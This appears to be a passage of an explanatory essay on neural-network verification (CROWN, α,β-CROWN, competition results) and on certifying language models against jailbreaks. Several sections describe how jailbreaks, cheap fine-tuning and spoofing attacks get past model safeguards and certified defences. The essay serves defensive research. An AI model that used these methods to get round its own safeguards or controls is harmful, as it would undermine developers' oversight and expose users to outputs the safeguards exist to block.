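Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so a program can adjust the slopes within that range and the proof still holds. A different group, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), used gradient ascent in *Fast and Complete* to find the slopes that give the best final bound, a method now known as α-CROWN. In the worked example, this would give a slope of 3/4 and a bound of 0.5.

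That is still below the true minimum of 0.75. To close the gap, a verifier can split the problem in two, as Reluplex does, with one ReLU active in the first part and inactive in the second. It then bounds each part and splits again where the bound is too weak. This procedure, called branch and bound, eventually settles every case if the bounds properly account for the splits, but CROWN's bounds do not.

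In the part of the example where x₁ + x₂ is negative, the first ReLU outputs zero, and CROWN's lower bound becomes −0.75x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 2. The minimum of this bound over the whole square is −0.25, at (2, −1), but that point is outside this part because x₁ + x₂ equals 1 there.

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solved this by adding a multiple β of the split condition to the bound. In the example, the added term is β × (x₁ + x₂), which is negative throughout the part being checked, so the sum is still a valid lower bound. With β = 0.75, the bound becomes 1.5x₂ + 2, and its minimum rises from −0.25 to 0.5. Splitting on the second ReLU as well makes the margin linear in every part and yields the exact answer, 0.75.

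Earlier verifiers handled split conditions with linear programming, which is hard to run in parallel. β-CROWN mainly uses matrix multiplications, so a graphics card can process many parts of the split problem at once. Wang and colleagues report that it was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programming.

### Who wrote α,β-CROWN

These methods became the verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) in 2021. The award lists nine people, including Huan Zhang and Cho-Jui Hsieh from the CROWN paper. Chen and Weng are not among them and did not write the α-CROWN or β-CROWN papers. Chen's contribution to the verifier is therefore the 2018 algorithm it builds on. Zhang now leads the team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign with his student Xiangru Zhong.

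The tool has since spread beyond research groups. The engineering software MATLAB has offered an interface to it since release R2026a, which MathWorks demonstrates in *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

### Results in the competition

VNN-COMP gives every tool the same problems and hardware of equal cost. A tool earns points for proving a property or finding a counterexample, and loses 15 times as many for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025, according to *Clip-and-Verify*, a paper by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues that describes one of its later speed-ups. The competition had 8 teams and 25 benchmarks in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), and grew to 11 teams and 30 benchmarks in July 2026.

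α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In the main track it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It received one penalty, in a benchmark that its own team had designed to catch unsound verifiers by hiding counterexamples. The penalty category covers both wrong answers and missing counterexamples, so this need not have been a false proof.

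Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 problems solved. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. It too optimises ReLU slopes the way α-CROWN does.

One entry, SuperSimple, shows how much the basic algorithm can prove by itself. It searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits a problem. It produced 544 proofs, a little over a quarter of the winner's total. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, it proved 120 properties, one fewer than the winner. The overall comparison is somewhat unfair because the designers of some benchmarks had removed problems that CROWN could already solve.

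### How far verification now scales

α,β-CROWN and two other tools solved all 186 problems in the benchmark based on the Reluplex paper's aircraft networks, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. Some of these problems had originally taken days to solve.

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its robustness properties, with an average time limit of 20 minutes per property. The allowed changes ranged from a single pixel to the whole picture. This is a large advance on the networks of 2018, although proofs of 18 chosen properties give little information about how the classifier behaves on other pictures or under larger changes.

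α,β-CROWN can still fail to reach an answer on much smaller networks. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, ran it on six convolutional networks that he had trained to be certifiable. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, 2,994 of 60,000 checks (5%) ended without an answer. For one wide CIFAR-10 network, the share was 14%. In a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers with weights restricted to +1 and −1, no tool proved any of the 45 properties. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them and left 9 undecided.

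Kaulen's results also show how much certificates have improved. For his standard CIFAR-10 network, α,β-CROWN proved that 66% of test images are still classified correctly under any l-infinity alteration up to 2/255, or about 0.0078. This radius is more than four times the average of 0.00169 in the CROWN paper, and the guarantee covers every other class instead of one random target. Better verification explains only part of the gain, because the 2018 networks had not been trained to be certifiable.

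Transformers are harder because their attention mechanism contains more kinds of nonlinear function. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters; VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many. Chen also wrote a paper with Dennis Wei and others on bounds for softmax, the function that converts attention scores into weights. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) cites that paper.

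Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, computed CROWN bounds for a layer with about 1.07 billion weights by dividing it between two graphics cards, which halved the memory each card needed. The network had a single hidden layer, and the experiment measured memory use without trying to certify a useful classifier. Dividing deeper networks this way made the bounds much looser. A second method, which divides only the stored weights, left the bounds unchanged but saved less memory. When they added branch and bound, the most memory went to the adjustable slopes, which the verifier stores separately for each neuron.

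## What certificates can contribute to AI safety

In a 2019 interview for TechTalks' *Robust AI*, Pin-Yu Chen discussed CNN-Cert, the version of CROWN for convolutional networks. According to the interviewer, he hoped that certification methods like this would help establish standards that AI models must meet before deployment. His example was self-driving cars. A car's classifier has to recognise a stop sign in varied conditions and despite attempts to fool it, and high accuracy on ordinary test pictures does not show that it will.

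Each certificate applies to a single input. Chen told TechTalks that one cannot simply sort models into robust and fragile ones, because some images are easier to manipulate than others. This complicates any standard based on certificates, because a regulator would have to choose the test images, the radius and the share of images that must pass, and a model that met the standard could still fail on other images.

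IBM Research's *Preparing deep learning for the real world*, an article from about 2020 on work by Chen and others, recommends that AI developers follow car makers in using collision tests, safety certification and warranties. A certificate is better than a crash test in one respect, because it covers every alteration within its radius and not just the few that someone tried. But an attacker can choose an alteration that the certificate doesn't cover, whereas car accidents aren't planned to exploit gaps in crash tests.

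### Chen's move to generative AI

Much of Chen's recent work concerns models that generate text and images. In an October workshop talk, *Exploring and Mitigating Safety Risks for Generative AI*, Chen (2025) described two ways a language model's safeguards fail. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. Fine-tuning, or further training on a user's own data, can weaken the refusals. Chen and his co-authors had found that fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than $0.20, was enough to remove the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that even harmless training data could accidentally weaken them.

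Fine-tuning would also be a problem for certificates, because a proof about a network holds only for the weights it was computed for. The remedies in Chen's talk were detectors, defensive prompts, safer fine-tuning and deliberate attempts to break models, and did not include certificates. He said that no single solution worked for every case.

Chen's paper *Computational Safety for Generative AI*, first posted in February 2025, treats a range of safety problems as statistical tests between two hypotheses, such as "this prompt is a jailbreak" and "this prompt is legitimate". Chen treats jailbreak prompts as the counterpart of adversarial examples and argues that developers can adapt older methods.

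One of his examples, Gradient Cuff, estimates how steeply a model's output changes near an input, as CLEVER does. It adds random noise to a prompt's numerical representation and estimates how steeply the model's tendency to refuse changes. Jailbreak prompts tend to give steeper changes than harmless ones, so the program flags any prompt whose estimate exceeds a threshold. The operator sets the threshold by checking how many harmless prompts it would reject.

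Chen compared seven defences against six kinds of jailbreak on Vicuna-7B, a small open language model. Two of his group's methods, Gradient Cuff and Token Highlighter, greatly reduced the attacks' success while leaving the model about as useful as before. A rival method, semantic smoothing, stopped more attacks but cut the model's score for helpful answers by more than half. The comparison tested the defences against known attacks, and CLEVER and CROWN were meant to improve on that kind of evidence. The paper mentions safety certification only in a list of topics to develop.

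### The Retention Score

Li, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Retention Score*, tried to bring certificates to vision-language models, which take a picture and a text prompt and answer in text. A diffusion model generates variations of a picture, the vision-language model responds to each one, and a separate classifier, the judge, estimates the probability that the response is toxic. The image score is

√(π/2) × the average of max(P(non-toxic) − P(toxic), 0).

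The difference between the two probabilities is at most 1, so no model can score above 1.253.

Li and colleagues present this score as a certificate. Under their theorem, as the number of generated pictures approaches infinity, no alteration with an l2 size below the score can make the judge label the response toxic. The published scores come from finite samples, so they would be estimates even if the theorem were sound.

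A more serious problem is that the theorem draws a conclusion about one particular picture from a proof about an average over the generated pictures. Suppose a model responds harmlessly to every picture except those in one tiny region very close to the original. The generated pictures would almost never fall in that region, so the score would be close to 1.253, even though a far smaller alteration would produce a toxic response. The Retention Score is therefore a measurement that doesn't prove every alteration smaller than the score is harmless. CLEVER can likewise miss a small steep region.

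The score has some value as a measurement. MiniGPT-4 scored 0.577, InstructBLIP 0.513 and LLaVA 0.243, and an image attack succeeded less often against the models with higher scores, at 42%, 50% and 58% respectively. The text version of the score also ranked the three models in an order consistent with the results of an attack. Scoring LLaVA on images took 32.5 minutes, while attacking it took 1,005 minutes. The method needs only a model's responses, so Li and colleagues could also apply it to commercial systems. Google's Gemini Pro Vision scored 0.247 with its content filter off and 1.245 at the strictest setting.

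However, agreement on the order of three models is limited evidence, and the pattern does not hold within a single model. Among four groups of face pictures shown to LLaVA, pictures of men had the lowest score, which should mean the highest risk, but the attack succeeded against them least often. Chen has since co-written *GRE Score* (2026), on evaluating risk in language models.

### Certificates for wrong answers

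A certificate shows that nearby inputs get the same answer, but that answer may be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this problem "detection without distinction". If an attacker has already altered a picture so that the network misclassifies it, the altered picture can still have a certificate. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input would have a certificate for every input. This problem follows from the definition of a certificate, so it applies to CROWN as much as to any other method.

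The experiments on this problem mostly concern randomized smoothing, a probabilistic method that scales to large networks more easily than CROWN. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. The more one-sided the vote, the larger the certificate:

radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a lower limit on the winning class's share of the vote, p₂ is an upper limit on the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64 in the l2 norm. Like CLEVER, the method relies on sampling, but it estimates an average instead of a maximum, and statistical methods give reliable error limits for averages. The certificate holds at a stated confidence level and covers the voting procedure, not the original network.

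Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, showed that an attacker can deliberately obtain certificates for wrong answers. They made smooth changes to pictures, such as gradual shading, that look natural but are large in the usual norms. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the altered pictures had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for the originals. On ImageNet, the altered pictures had the larger average only at the lowest of three noise levels.

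Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked networks trained with CROWN-IBP, which Huan Zhang, Cho-Jui Hsieh and others introduced in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019). CROWN-IBP combines interval arithmetic with CROWN's bounds, so the results are directly relevant to CROWN's family of methods. For an l-infinity radius of 8/255, about 33% of the altered pictures received a wrong label together with a certificate, while only about 28% of the unaltered pictures received a correct label and a certificate. Ghiasi and colleagues point out that every certificate was still true, because the network did give the pictures around each altered picture the same label.

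Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026) report in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates* that imperceptible changes to ImageNet pictures led to wrong answers with larger certificates than the original pictures had. Their study concerns probabilistic certificates and includes DensePure, a recent defence of that kind.

Such spoofing requires an alteration at least as large as the certified radii of the original and altered pictures added together, because certified balls around pictures with different labels can't overlap. For example, turning a picture certified at 0.3 into a wrongly labelled one certified at 0.4 requires a change of at least 0.7. The alterations that Vo and colleagues found must therefore be more than twice the size of the original certificates, apart from rare statistical errors. Since those alterations were still invisible, the original certificates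 covered only a small part of the range of invisible changes.

Defenders of certificates can use the same argument in reply. If an attacker can change a picture by less than 0.4, and the picture that arrives has a certificate of 0.4, the attacker has not changed the network's answer. Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate gives this protection against an attacker with a known limit. They add that the answer may have been wrong to begin with, and that a real attacker may not stay within the limit.

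### Published certificates and misplaced trust

Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Et Tu Certifications* that certificates can also help an attacker. A certificate shows which alterations are not worth trying. Once the attacker has found an alteration that works, a certificate around the altered picture shows how far they can shrink the alteration without losing its effect.

On CIFAR-10 at noise level σ = 0.5, their attack found the smallest alteration of any method tested for 87% of the pictures it attacked successfully. Its median alteration was 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the best standard attack. It was less reliable on ImageNet, where it succeeded on 63% of pictures at the same noise level, compared with 82% for the standard attack.

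Most of these tests used randomized smoothing. Cullen and colleagues also beat the standard attack on a small digit classifier certified with interval arithmetic. This suggests that CROWN's certificates could help an attacker too, though the main experiments did not include CROWN. Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping certificates secret and releasing only the predicted class. For CROWN, this would work only if the network's weights were also secret, since anyone with the weights can compute the certificates.

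In the 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues discuss the problems facing people who would use certificates. A hospital or bank can learn very little from a radius of 2 unless it knows how far apart its ordinary inputs lie. Developers also lack a common basis for choosing a method. VNN-COMP compares tools related to CROWN but leaves out randomized smoothing. Managers may also drop other security measures when they see the word "guaranteed", even though the guarantee usually doesn't cover changes such as rotating a picture.

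They consider the reply that partial protection is better than none and that technical users understand the limits. They answer that the people who decide how to use a model are often not technical, and that the harm from false confidence can outweigh the benefit of a small certificate. This prediction about behaviour is plausible, but the paper has no user study to support it. Their claim that bound propagation is infeasible for complex networks also looks too strong, since α,β-CROWN has verified properties of a network as large as VGG-16. Their point about wrong answers holds for networks of any size.

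### Why image certificates do not carry over to language models

CROWN's certificates rely on the assumption that a small change to the input doesn't change its meaning. This is usually true of images, but text has no equivalent of changing a pixel's value by 2/255. Adding "not" can reverse an instruction, while a complete rewrite can preserve its meaning. One can define distances between the vectors that represent words inside a model, but most points in a ball around such a vector don't correspond to any text, and a paraphrase may lie far outside the ball.

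Jailbreaks don't have to stay close to any particular prompt. Some add a string of characters to a request, but others set up a role-play or fill the prompt with invented conversations. A proof that a model refuses every prompt within some small distance of a harmful request would not cover these.

The property to certify is also harder to define for a language model's output than for an image classifier's. An image classifier has a fixed list of classes, so "the answer stays the same" translates directly into a positive margin. A language model can write countless responses, and nobody has a formula that separates the harmful ones from the rest. Chen writes in *Computational Safety for Generative AI* that a safety hypothesis depends on context and usually has no clear mathematical definition. Researchers therefore use a judge, which may be a list of refusal phrases or another language model.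 A proof that the judge will approve every response doesn't guarantee that the responses are safe, because the judge can be wrong. If the judge is a language model, an attack may fool both models at once.

These obstacles would remain even if CROWN could handle the largest language models. It could then bound the difference between the scores of two possible next words, but someone would still have to specify which words are harmful in which contexts.

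### Guarantees for language models

Researchers have nonetheless proved some things about language models, usually by narrowing the claim. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) introduced erase-and-check in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. Suppose a safety filter recognises a harmful request, and an attacker tries to hide it by adding up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) at the end. The method runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. One of these versions is the original request, so the filter catches it whatever the attacker added.

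This proof needs no measure of distance between meanings. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues guaranteed detection of more than 90% of the harmful prompts they tested. But the guarantee covers only requests that the filter recognises in their plain form, so it does not extend to a reworded request or a role-play. The method also takes a lot of computation when the attacker can insert tokens anywhere. A prompt of 100 tokens with up to five insertions has about 79 million versions to check, and each one is another chance to reject a harmless prompt by mistake.

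SmoothLLM, by Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), adapts randomized smoothing to text. It changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the model has been jailbroken. Its guarantee assumes that an attack stops working once enough of its characters change. This was reasonable for the fragile character strings that Robey and colleagues studied, but a jailbreak in ordinary prose can survive many spelling mistakes.

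A different approach is to bound how often a model fails. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024) do this for bias in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* by drawing prompts at random from a precisely defined distribution. For instance, if a model gave no bad responses to 1,000 independent prompts, we could be 95% confident that its failure rate on that distribution is below 0.3%. This method works for a model of any size, even one whose weights are secret. It requires a way to recognise bad responses, and it offers little protection against attackers, who will search for prompts that cause failures instead of drawing them at random.

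### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world, which would be far more ambitious than any of these. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in that model. Their co-authors include Clark Barrett, who helped write Reluplex, and Christian Szegedy, who first reported adversarial examples in neural networks.

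A CROWN certificate has the same structure on a small scale. Its world model is a ball of possible alterations to the input, its specification is that the answer must not change, and CROWN is the verifier. Research since 2018 has greatly improved the verifier, but the critics object mainly to the other two components, because attackers can go outside the ball and an unchanged answer can still be wrong.

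Andrew Dickson (2024) makes a similar objection to the larger programme in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. A proof is about a mathematical model, and he doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats accurately enough, or measure the state of the world well enough to use such a model. For example, proving that a new molecule is harmless would require predicting its effects throughout the human body, and more powerful methods of finding proofs would not provide the biological knowledge needed to do that.

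Advocates reply that a world model need not be exact. It can include every outcome scientists consider plausible, and the guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm. They also expect AI to help write the models and specifications, which people could inspect. They argue that testing alone cannot justify trust in a system that may behave differently once its actions have serious consequences.

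Under the cautious model, a system that must be safe in every plausible outcome may be allowed to do very little. Engineers must also check by observation whether the model has left out something important, because a proof cannot show this. The case for guarantees is therefore strongest where engineers already have good equations and clear rules, as with the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified. A general-purpose assistant used by millions of people has neither, but a developer could still seek proofs for narrower parts of it, such as the software that limits which files it can open or which payments it can make.
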